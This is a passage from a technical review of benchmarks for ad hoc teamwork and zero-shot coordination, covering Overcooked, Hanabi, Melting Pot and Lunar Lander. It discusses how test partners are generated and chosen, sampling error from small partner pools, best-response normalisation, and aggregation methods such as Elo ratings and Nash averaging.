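Setting 1 resembles a random split, and setting 3 resembles holding out one hospital's data. Melting Pot has no counterpart to setting 1 because it keeps its background agents out of training. With all three settings, researchers can check whether an agent that fails with new partners can handle familiar ones. Four representative offline methods showed clear limitations on the benchmark. The labels still depend on choices made by Melting Pot's designers.

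### Holding out whole families of partners

Simmons and colleagues hold out partners much as DomainBed holds out styles of picture. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters, and they have to land it together. The researchers trained main-engine agents with partners from four families:

- *constrained* partners, which react with a delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds, as people do, and cannot perceive small changes in speed or tilt
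- *PBT* partners, from a population of agents that learn alongside one another
- *FCP* partners, which are copies of self-play agents saved at three levels of skill
- *MARL* partners, which learn jointly with the agent.

They trained ten agents per family and tested each with 15 partners from every family, for 96,000 episodes in total. Even the partners from the familiar family were new to the agents, except that each MARL agent's own training partner was among the 15. Like WILDS, the study therefore measures performance both on new items from a familiar source and on items from a new source.

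The first two columns of scores in the table below are published averages. The other two are calculated from those averages and the published differences between agents.

| Agent trained with | Own family | All other families | Constrained partners only | Other families, without constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | 192.9 | 267.9 |
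| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | 182.6 | 257.6 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | 173.5 | 247.3 |

The agents trained with constrained partners gained 63.1 points when they moved to unfamiliar families, while the PBT agents lost 34.9 and the FCP agents lost 47.6. The MARL agents' loss of 19.9 could be due to chance. Simmons and colleagues infer that, unlike their own agents, PBT and FCP agents depend on the procedure that generated their partners.

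They also acknowledge that constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so the agents trained with them started from the lowest score and could improve more easily, which weakens this inference. The other agents met this hardest family as unfamiliar partners, which lowered their scores. Without the constrained partners, the PBT agents' loss shrinks from 35 points to 10 and the FCP agents' from 48 to about 22, while the MARL agents gain about 5. Much of the apparent dependence on familiar partners therefore came from differences in how hard the partners were.

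It is fairer to compare different agents with the same partners. With partner families that neither agent had trained with, the researchers' agents scored 4.5 points below the PBT agents and 4.0 above the FCP agents, and both differences could be due to chance. They scored 27.5 points above the MARL agents. With constrained partners, they scored 20.8 points above the FCP agents, but only the researchers' agents had trained with that family. The evidence supports the researchers' more modest conclusion that training with slow and inconsistent partners does not make agents perform worse with competent ones.

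In a pilot study, the constraints made the agents more humanlike, but the constrained agents still differed from people much more than people differed from one another. The researchers had 20 people play the game alone and compared 22 features of their play, such as how long they held down each control, with those of the agents. The constrained agents were a distance of 4.12 from the people and the unconstrained agents were 7.41 from them, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart.

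### From trained teammates to rule-based ones

The benchmark ICRL4AHT pairs agents with partners very different from those they trained with and checks whether the agents adapt. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built it on OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game. Each cook sees only the five-by-five area around it, and the recipe changes after each correct delivery. The team earns 20 points for a correct dish and loses 20 for a wrong one. In some kitchens, the team also loses 5 points for pressing a button that displays the recipe.

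A model that uses *in-context reinforcement learning* receives a record of its own recent play as input and should use it to improve while its weights stay fixed. Such a model could in principle infer from this record what kind of teammate it has. Jing and colleagues tested two main methods. Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains the model on the learning histories of other agents so that it can imitate how they improve. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains the model to predict what a fully trained agent would do in the same situation.

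For the training data in each kitchen, the researchers used 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a new agent with each of them, recorded about 1.2 billion steps of play and kept the 150 million or so that showed the clearest improvement. All the test teammates follow hand-written rules. They belong to four families, with five variants each, listed here from the least to the most self-sufficient:

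- *recipe-aware* teammates try to find out the current recipe and follow it, but get little done by themselves
- *territory* teammates mostly stay in their own part of the kitchen
- *assembly-line* teammates specialise, for example in fetching ingredients or in delivering dishes
- *utility-greedy* teammates do whichever task currently seems most valuable, and can run the kitchen alone.

To check that the test partners really differed from the training partners, the researchers put trained and rule-based teammates in the same situations. The two kinds of teammate typically chose different actions more than half the time.

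The benchmark has two tracks. In the teammate track, the agent plays with rule-based teammates in six kitchens it trained in. The researchers ran 100 episodes with each teammate and compared the results with those of an agent that acts at random. The table gives averages over the six kitchens, calculated from the published scores.

| Test teammates | AD | DPT | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
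| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Overall, the trained agents scored about the same as the random one. Most of the points came from games with utility-greedy teammates. Without those games, the averages fall to 1.7 points for AD, 0.8 for DPT and 1.3 for the random agent. In four kitchens, AD and DPT both earned exactly 40 points, the value of two correct dishes, with these teammates, and the random agent earned between 35 and 40. The teammate was probably doing all the work, so we can learn almost nothing about the agent from these scores.

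The scores in individual kitchens are more mixed. Jing and colleagues emphasise that the trained agents often did worse than random play, but AD and DPT averaged more than the random agent in five of the six kitchens. Some of these leads may have little to do with teamwork. In one kitchen with a recipe button, both were ahead by about 5 points with every family, which is what the random agent would lose by pressing the button once per episode. The lead in another kitchen looks more meaningful, with DPT averaging 9.1 points and AD 5.5, against 0.2 for random play. Losses in the sixth kitchen cancelled most of these gains. The random agent scored zero there, while AD averaged −7.9 and DPT averaged −15.9 overall and −23.4 with recipe-aware teammates.

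The agents also showed little sign of learning about their teammates. If they had learned, their scores should have risen over the 100 episodes, but scores stayed almost flat, with the average for the last 20 episodes close to that for the first 20. The researchers tried longer records of play, larger models, a different kind of memory and direct information about the teammate's actions. Some of these changes raised scores in some kitchens, but none made the agents adapt consistently. A third method, which learns to maximise reward instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 points.

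The second track is meant to test agents in new kitchens, but it also uses the rule-based teammates, so both the kitchen and the partner change. In one case, the agents trained in a small kitchen and were tested in its mirror image, with the pot at the bottom instead of the top. With utility-greedy teammates, the random agent earned 17.9 points there, AD 3.3 and DPT 2.3, so the trained agents may have got in the way of teammates who could cook alone. Across both new kitchens, the random agent averaged 8.0 points, DPT 6.9 and AD 2.6. Measuring how much of the failure was due to the kitchen would also require testing the agents in the new kitchens with trained teammates like those they had practised with.

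The researchers ran such a comparison for the teammate track, testing AD and DPT in familiar kitchens with held-out trained teammates. These differed much less from the training partners than teammates following hand-written rules did. Scores were moderately better, but the agents still improved little during play. The difference between training and test partners therefore explains some of the low scores, but these agents had trouble adapting even to new partners of a familiar kind.

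## Where test partners come from and how many are needed

Researchers who need test photographs can choose from millions that people took for other reasons. Games like Overcooked have no such supply of partners apart from human players, so someone has to make artificial ones. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed scoring agents with a held-out pool of teammates and predicted that standard pools would become available. But *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, points out that researchers often still design their own test partners, which makes results hard to compare.

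In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found drawbacks in every common kind of test partner. Nobody can exactly repeat a session with people. Rule-based partners take a lot of work to write for complex games, and agents that act at random are not competent teammates. Self-play agents are easy to produce, but many training methods also use them as practice partners, and the researchers found that two populations of self-play agents behaved alike despite different seeds, settings and network designs. In cross-play between finished agents, some may meet their own training partners or even themselves. Removing those pairings would leave each agent with a different set of partners, so their scores would no longer be comparable.

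### Making partners by rewarding events

ZSC-Eval is a set of tools for making test partners and scoring agents with them. Like Melting Pot's designers, Wang and colleagues train partners by rewarding events in the game, but they draw the rewards at random from a prepared list instead of designing each one for a chosen behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, a partner's reward in state s after the players' actions a is

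r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ wⱼ · φⱼ(s, a)

Here r is the game's ordinary reward, φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that event's weight. In Overcooked, the weight for taking an onion from its dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10, and the weight for delivering a soup can be −20 or 0. A cook that loses 20 points for every onion it takes will tend to leave the onions to its teammate. At most three events can have nonzero weights, which rules out very strange combinations, and the ordinary reward gives the partner a reason not to sabotage the team.

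For each reward function r_w, Wang and colleagues trained two agents together. One received r_w and became a candidate for the test. The other received only the ordinary reward and learned to play as well as possible with the candidate, which made it an approximation of the candidate's *best response*, the policy that earns the highest return with a given partner. They made up to 194 candidates per kitchen and discarded any that could not deliver a soup even with this teammate.

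### Choosing partners that need different help

Random rewards can produce many candidate partners that need the same kind of teammate. An agent that happened to be that kind of teammate would score well without being adaptable, so Wang and colleagues select a smaller, more varied group.

Wang and colleagues look for partners whose best responses differ, rather than those who behave most differently, because partners can behave differently and still need the same help. Suppose two cooks both fill the pot with onions and never serve the soup, but one then waits by the pot while the other wanders around the kitchen. Both need a teammate who fetches a plate and serves, so an agent with only this skill would pass the test with either cook. A third cook, who serves but never fills the pot, would reveal that the agent can't fill it.

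To describe a best response, they count how often it triggers each event in an average episode. This gives a list of numbers, θᵢ, for the best response to candidate i. The similarity of two best responses is Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, the sum of the products of their counts. The diversity of a group is the determinant of the table of all these similarities. For two candidates, the determinant is

det K = |θ₁|² · |θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

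where |θ| is the length of the list when we draw it as an arrow. This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span. Suppose there are only two events, filling the pot and serving. If one best response has the counts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the determinant is 1. If the other has (0.8, 0.6), the determinant falls to 0.36, and if both have (1, 0), it is 0. With more candidates, the determinant is a squared volume, and it is large when the best responses point in many different directions.

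There are usually too many possible groups to check them all. For example, 12 partners can be chosen from 60 candidates in about 1.4 trillion ways. Wang and colleagues therefore draw groups at random, with probability proportional to each group's determinant, and keep the best one they find. They then add earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when these earned about half their final score with the best response, so that the test also includes less skilled teammates. This produced 30 test partners in two kitchens and 20 in the others.

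In one kitchen, the researchers compared this rule with choosing the partners whose own behaviour differed most. Their rule gave more diverse best responses, which is unsurprising because it maximises that diversity. The partners it selected also behaved more differently from one another, which is a more informative result.

The procedure can only detect differences that appear in the event counts. In a ring-shaped kitchen, one partner may need a teammate who walks clockwise and another a teammate who walks anticlockwise. If the list has a single event for movement, both best responses could have the same counts, and the procedure would treat these incompatible partners as equivalent. The list must also be long enough, because the determinant is always zero for a group with more members than the list has kinds of event. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers need to understand the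 game thoroughly to write the list and can hardly think of every relevant event.

The test partners may also be more familiar to some agents than to others. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), one of the training methods that Wang and colleagues tested, builds many of its training partners much as the test partners are built, by rewarding events. HSP ranked first in 48% of ZSC-Eval's comparisons in Overcooked, more often than any other method. Its agents had never played with the test partners, but some of this lead may come from practice with similar ones. Wang and colleagues criticise tests with self-play agents for the same kind of overlap between training and test partners.

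### The comparison with people

To check whether testing with the artificial partners gives the same ranking as testing with people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants through a university and got valid data from 145. Each participant played one round of about a minute with each of seven agents in two kitchens, without knowing which method had produced which agent. The published comparison covers five methods. HSP, MEP and FCP train an agent with a prepared population, COLE keeps adding agents to its population to correct failures of cooperation, and the fifth method is ordinary self-play.

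The table gives each method's rank and the correlation between each ranking and the ranking with people.

| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
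| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval's ranking of the methods came closest to the ranking with people in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, it matched the ranking with people as closely as the human proxies did. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, which for five methods equal 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. In Coordination Ring, HSP and FCP swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.90.

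Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking from people, so a random ranking would do this well about 4% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because self-play came last with every kind of partner and any reasonable test would probably have put it there. Among the other four methods, ZSC-Eval's correlation in Coordination Ring is 0.80, which a random ranking would match or exceed one time in six. Its perfect agreement in Counter Circuit would happen by chance one time in 24.

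The poor results of the self-play partners depend heavily on COLE, which ranked fourth with people in both kitchens but second and first with the self-play partners. JaxAHT also found that COLE did best with partners from ordinary training, possibly because COLE's own population resembles them. The human study is good evidence that self-play partners can favour a method they resemble. But it covered only five methods and two kitchens, with the same participants in both, so it cannot establish how well ZSC-Eval would predict results with people in general.

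### Partners learned from human games

Recorded human games are the closest equivalent to ImageNet's photographs, because people played them for their own purposes before anyone planned a test. But a recording cannot respond to a new teammate, so researchers have to turn the recordings into a policy that can also choose moves in situations that never occurred in them.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live. They first trained a network to predict a human player's next move from everything that player had observed and done so far. This method, called *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning with the human move as the label.

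The resulting imitators were brittle. When they played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. In Hanabi, three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. One unusual move may take an imitator to a position that its human examples do not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued to train the imitators by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits. In words, they minimised

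(1 − λ) · (loss from playing the game) + λ · (distance from the original imitator)

The distance compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each move, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Training without this second term produced policies that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. The proxies trained with it averaged between 20.9 and 23.0 out of 25 points in self-play and scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

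The researchers then checked whether the proxies still played like people. In two-player games held out of training, the proxies' most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the original imitators' did. The human's move was among the proxies' four most likely moves 95% of the time. When a hint was available, the proxies gave one on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% in the human games. These checks compare the proxies with recorded games and with themselves, so they do not show how the proxies would play with a person. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would require direct play with people, which they leave to future work.

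The proxies also represent a particular group of players. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the website learn and combine. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still leaves plenty of variety, because players combine the strategies in different ways. But families playing Hanabi at home may never have heard of these conventions.

In the challenge, other researchers build agents to play with these proxies. They receive 3,079 of the human games for training, and their agent then plays 1,000 test games with proxies that stay on the organisers' server. Among the first entries for two players, Off-Belief Learning came first with 21.04 points, although it uses no human data. Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions, scored 13.91. Hui and colleagues found the opposite order with their 40 self-play agents, where Off-Belief Learning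 came last. The two studies may have used different versions of the agents, but the reversal is large. Off-Belief Learning did better than any other entry with partners that play like the website's users, but it cannot cooperate with every competent stranger.

Another entry was the best response to an imitator. It scored 19.41 when its developers trained the imitator on the 1,858 two-player games available to participants. It scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other, when they used an imitator trained on all the two-player human games. In the second case, the training and test partners came from the same human data, so little distribution shift remained.

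### Why 120 episodes can be a sample of 12

The two-player and three-player challenges each have only two proxies. An agent's 1,000 games show precisely how well it plays with those proxies, but little about how much its score would change with other partners. The two proxies also cooperated well with each other, which suggests that their conventions are compatible, so they may differ less than two randomly chosen players would.

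In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a larger pool. They adapted ZSC-Eval's procedure to Burrito, a cooking game in which each cook sees only a small area around itself. For each kitchen, they chose 12 of 24 candidate partners. Every agent played ten episodes with each of the 12, five in each starting position, for a total of 120 episodes per kitchen but with only 12 partners.

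The number of partners and the number of episodes reduce different errors. Suppose the partners are independent draws from some population. With k partners and m episodes per partner, the variance of the average score is

σ²(partners) / k + σ²(episodes) / (k · m)

The first term comes from differences between partners and the second from luck within episodes. Running more episodes with the same partners reduces only the second term. For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between partners and 0.20 between episodes with the same partner. Twelve partners with ten episodes each then give a standard error of 0.074. Raising the number of episodes per partner from 10 to 100 lowers this only to 0.072, while spreading the original 120 episodes over 120 partners would lower it to 0.029.

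Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error without any assumption about these standard deviations. For 12 independent partners and a score between 0 and 1, the 95% margin is √(ln 40 / 24), or about 0.39 either way. An agent that averages 0.6 could have a true average between 0.21 and 0.99 in the population of partners. This is a worst-case margin. With the standard deviations in the example, a conventional confidence interval would be about 0.16 either way, so a comparison could still miss large differences between agents.

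The table compares Hoeffding margins for several tests. In one column, every episode counts as an independent draw, and in the other, only the partners do. Each row is for one agent in one game or kitchen, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Test | Partners | Episodes | Margin if episodes count | Margin if partners count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi challenge, two players | 2 | 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.96 |
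| Yang and colleagues, Melting Pot | 3 | 300 | ±0.08 | ±0.78 |
| Yang and colleagues, Burrito | 12 | 120 | ±0.12 | ±0.39 |
| ZSC-Eval, most kitchens | 20 | 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.30 |
| Wang and colleagues, people | 145 | 145 | ±0.11 | ±0.11 |

The study with people has fewer episodes than most of the other tests but by far the most partners, so it is the best sample of partners in the table. However, its participants were all aged 18 to 35 and came from one university's recruitment platform.

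Even the right-hand column overstates the value of the artificial partners, because researchers did not draw them independently. Yang and colleagues generated 24 candidates for each kitchen from all the combinations of a fixed set of likes and dislikes, such as washing plates or grilling meat, then chose the 12 whose best responses differed most. Each choice therefore depended on the others, since a candidate was less likely to be chosen if the pool already had one with a similar best response. In ZSC-Eval, each half-skilled partner is also an earlier version of another partner in the pool. Bledsoe's handwriting samples had the same problem, because several characters came from the same writer.

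Deliberate selection can still be sensible, because 12 random draws might miss the kind of partner who refuses to wash plates, while a varied selection would probably include one. Opinion pollsters similarly make sure to interview people from every region, but they know how many people live in each region and can weight the answers accordingly. Nobody knows what share of future partners each of the 12 selected partners represents, so their average does not estimate an average over any known population, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it.

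Published error margins often don't reflect how much a result depends on the choice of test partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023), for example, repeated its training with four seeds, tested the agents with partners that followed hand-written rules, and reported a 95% confidence interval across the seeds. This interval shows how much the result might change if the agents were trained again, but not how much it might change if someone else wrote the partners.

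Comparisons between agents can be more reliable than the scores themselves, because all the agents meet the same partners. If one agent scores higher than another with each of 12 independently drawn partners, chance is an unlikely explanation, since an agent that was better with only half of the population would do this once in 4,096 tests on average. But if each agent is better with some of the partners, the result depends on how many partners in the pool suit each agent.

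### How the mix of partners can decide the ranking

Suppose, as in the button game, that there are two types of partner, A and B. Agent X scores 0.9 with type A and 0.3 with type B, while agent Y scores 0.6 with both. If p is the share of type A in the pool, X averages

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

This is more than 0.6 only if p is greater than one half. In a pool of 12, X leads by 0.65 to 0.60 if seven partners are of type A, and trails by 0.55 to 0.60 if five are. The mix of partners alone can therefore reverse the ranking, even if both agents' scores with each type are accurate.

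A random draw of partners can rank X and Y in the wrong order by chance. If 60% of future partners are of type A, X is the better choice, with a true average of 0.66. But about 16% of random pools of 12 would contain five or fewer partners of type A and rank Y first. Another 18% would contain six of each type and produce a tie.

Researchers who choose the pool also choose p, even if they don't intend to. They usually give every partner in the pool equal weight, as JaxAHT does, so a type counts twice as much if the pool contains twice as many examples of it. ZSC-Eval's selection rule reduces such duplication, so a need shared by 50 candidates may count no more than a need that only one candidate has. This suits a developer who wants an agent to cope with unusual partners, but it could mislead one whose agent will nearly always meet the common kind.

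A test with people suggests that such reversals can happen in practice. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts with more than 500 hours of experience each played Hanabi with a wide range of people. Both AI agents outscored the experts overall. They generally did better than the experts when playing with non-experts, but the experts had a clear lead when playing with other experts. Each group played few games, so these differences are uncertain. If they are real, a test with enough expert partners would have ranked the human experts first.

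## Scoring an agent when there is no correct answer

A perfect program would make no errors on ImageNet, but a perfect teammate in Overcooked may deliver five dishes with a skilled partner and only one with a partner who keeps blocking the way. To judge an agent's return, researchers therefore need to know how much it could have earned with the same partner.

### Dividing by the best response

Wang and colleagues introduced a score for this purpose in ZSC-Eval. They divide an agent's return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response:

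J(π, partner) / J(BR(partner), partner)

Here π is the agent's policy and BR(partner) is the best response to that partner. Under this *best-response normalisation*, an agent scores 1 if it earns as much as any agent could with the partner, and 0.5 if it earns half as much. Wang and colleagues call the combined score over all test partners *best-response proximity*, or BR-Prox.

Suppose two agents, P and Q, play with the same two partners.

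| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, return | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| P, return | 60 | 18 | 39 |
| Q, return | 80 | 6 | 43 |
| P, normalised | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Q, normalised | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Q earns more points on average, but P earns a larger average share of the maximum possible score, which is 100 with partner 1 and 20 with partner 2. Dividing by these maximums makes a point earned with partner 2 count five times as much as a point earned with partner 1. A restaurant owner who cares only about the number of dishes should choose Q, while a developer who wants every user to have a capable teammate may prefer P.

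Subtracting instead of dividing would not have this effect. P falls short of the best response by 21 points on average and Q by 17, so Q still leads. Ranking agents by average shortfall always gives the same order as ranking them by average return, because every agent's returns are subtracted from the same best-response returns.

Normalised scores can reveal weaknesses that raw returns hide. When Wang and colleagues split their test partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half, agents got lower normalised scores with the more skilled half. The same results might have looked like a success in raw returns, because a skilled partner tends to earn more points with any agent.

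### Estimating the best response

In most games of this kind, nobody knows the exact best response to a partner. Researchers usually train an agent with that partner and use the agent's return as an estimate of the best possible return. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the agent was trained.

Leibo and colleagues ran into this problem with Melting Pot. To get a rough estimate of the highest attainable score in a test scenario, they trained an agent called an *exploiter* directly on that scenario for up to a billion steps. They used an agent that acts at random to estimate the lowest. But the exploiters sometimes scored lower than agents that had never seen the scenario. In one King of the Hill scenario, V-MPO averaged 627.8 points and the exploiter −991.1, slightly less than random play. They explain that the background agents were strong opponents, so it was hard to learn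 to beat them. In self-play, an agent's opponents start out as weak as it is and improve along with it.

In Clean Up, the exploiters did badly because each pursued only its own points. In the scenario with three background agents that never clean, the exploiters earned nothing, while V-MPO agents trained with shared rewards earned 28.4 points each. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards might provide a better upper bound in such games.

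Since the exploiter was not always the best agent, Leibo and colleagues gave a score of 1 to the agent that did best in a scenario and 0 to the one that did worst. An agent's score therefore depends on which other agents are in the comparison. In the King of the Hill scenario, A3C averaged −895.0 points, which gave it a score of 0.06. Without V-MPO in the comparison, A3C would have been the best agent and scored 1 for the same play.

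A normalised score also depends on its lower reference point. In one scenario of a Melting Pot cooking game, the exploiter earned 268.0 points and the random agent 247.8, presumably because the background agents did nearly all the cooking. Best-response normalisation, which measures from zero, would give the random agent 0.92 and A3C, which earned 252.2 points, 0.94. Measuring from the random agent's return instead would give A3C only 0.22.

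For most of the test teammates, JaxAHT trained a new agent with that teammate alone for 10 million steps. It then paired every one of these agents with every teammate and used the highest return with each teammate as the estimate for that teammate. Agents that had trained with many different teammates sometimes exceeded these estimates. JaxAHT suggests that some teammates are hard to learn from alone, and that practice with others helps. It raised the estimates to the highest return seen with each teammate before calculating the final scores.

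An estimate of the best return that is too low makes every agent look better than it is. It can also change the agents' ranking, because the error may be larger for some partners than for others. In the example with P and Q, P leads as long as the true best return with partner 2 is below 60, which is three times the estimate of 20.

An error in a best-response estimate is most like a wrong label in ImageNet. Wrong labels were so rare that they could change a program's score by only about 0.3 percentage points, but errors in a best-response estimate have no such limit. They are probably largest for partners who are hard to learn from, who are the partners a test of adaptability needs most.

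Researchers also compare programs with people who take the same test. A program may beat people simply because it is better, since human scores are not an upper limit. But if an agent reliably beats a supposed best response, the estimate of the best possible score was too low.

### Comparing training methods in JaxAHT

JaxAHT used these scores to compare training methods on five tasks: two sizes of a game in which players collect food on a grid, two Overcooked kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. The test teammates included hand-written programs, agents from four training methods and, in the food game and Overcooked, agents based on human play. For each method and task, JaxAHT tried up to 140 settings and chose the best one using a separate group of validation teammates. It gave competing methods equal amounts of training.

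No method came first on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each won at least one. ROTATE repeatedly creates teammates with whom the agent falls far short of the best response, then trains the agent with them. CoMeDi creates teammates that play well with copies of themselves but badly with the teammates it created earlier. FCP's success surprised the developers because it is simpler than later methods, which were meant to overcome its limitations. They suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of computing less carefully.

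CoMeDi may have had an advantage because it is also one of the four methods that produced the test teammates. The validation teammates came from the same four methods, so the developers tuned every agent for the same kinds of partners it would meet in the test.

They also tested two methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, in which the agent learns to summarise its teammate's behaviour and uses the summary to choose its actions. MeLIBA did much better in Overcooked than PPO, a standard method without this component. In the food game, all three performed similarly, and in the small Hanabi game, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. The developers suspect that the summary helps mainly when partners have different roles, such as fetching onions or delivering dishes. Testing only in Overcooked would have made MeLIBA look like a general improvement.

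### What the other players earn

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share one return, so whatever is best for the agent is also best for its partner. In a mixed-motive game, the best response may be to exploit the partner. The exploiter that trained with seven cooperators in Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma earned 55.7 points, about twice as much as an ordinary OPRE agent. If researchers used its return as the reference, an agent would have to exploit the cooperators to score well.

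Leibo and colleagues therefore propose two further measures. One is the *background return*, the average return of the background agents. The other is how equally the background agents' returns are distributed:

equality = 1 − Σ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m · Σ rᵢ)

Here m is the number of background agents and rᵢ is the return of agent i, with negative returns counted as zero. The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents and the second over all agents. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same amount and 1/m if one agent earns everything.

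Suppose a visitor joins seven players who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and each of the eight plays every other player once. As before, two cooperators earn 3 points each, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner earns nothing.

| Visitor | Visitor's return | Background return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Always defects | 28 | 18 | 1 |

The visitor scores higher by defecting, but everyone else scores lower. The harm does not show up in the equality measure, because all seven cooperators lose the same 3 points.

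Leibo and colleagues found a similar contrast. Agents trained with shared rewards generally scored lower, but background agents earned more on average when playing with them. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, in which the reward-sharing agents had not learned to do their part. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both defect, reward-sharing agents greatly increased the background agents' return, but it was distributed slightly less equally. Leibo and colleagues think the distribution became less equal because some background agents found a generous partner to exploit and others did not.

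### Averages and Elo ratings

An agent that plays with 20 test partners gets 20 scores, and researchers usually want to combine them into one. JaxAHT uses the mean. Wang and colleagues use the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of unusual results, but also of complete failures. Suppose an agent's normalised scores with eight partners are 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.61 and the interquartile mean is 0.75. If the two lowest scores rose to 0.7, the mean would rise to 0.78, but the interquartile mean would stay at 0.75.

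Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval. In a simplified football game, five of their seven methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with intervals about 0.15 wide, so it was unclear which of the five was best.

In competitive games, researchers often use Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. Each player has a rating r, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j is

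p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

A 200-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and ratings change more when the result is more surprising.

A single rating per player cannot describe a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors. All three options get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every pair, although the winner is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won almost every game against the program Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

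### Duplicates and Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also object that duplicates can change a ranking based on Elo or averages. If the test of P and Q contained four copies of partner 1, P's normalised mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.66 and Q's would rise from 0.55 to 0.70, so Q would rank above P although neither agent had changed. Duplicates are harder to recognise among partners than among photographs.

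Adding copies of a competitor can have the same effect. If agent A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, their average results are equal. A second copy of C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to, so B appears to be the best of the three.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called *Nash averaging*, which uses an imaginary game to weight the test items. One player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a test item and wants a low one. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. Each test item's weight in the average is its probability of being picked in the equilibrium.

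For the normalised scores of P and Q, the equilibrium gives partner 1 a weight of 3/4 and partner 2 a weight of 1/4:

- P: ¾ · 0.6 + ¼ · 0.9 = 0.675
- Q: ¾ · 0.8 + ¼ · 0.3 = 0.675

The agents tie. If the test contained four copies of partner 1, the copies would share the weight of 3/4, and both agents' scores would stay the same.

This protection can be a drawback when a type of partner is common in the test because it is common in the world. If nine in ten future partners resemble partner 2, P is clearly the better choice, with an average of 0.87 against 0.35 for Q. Under Nash averaging, the two would still tie. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't let users choose the weights, though users may have good reason to want different ones. They also note that a small change in the data can change the weights abruptly.

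When they applied the method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, the human baseline tied with the best programs. They inferred that programs had looked better than people on average because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. However, such ties are built into the method, since every agent that the first player picks with a probability above zero gets the same score.

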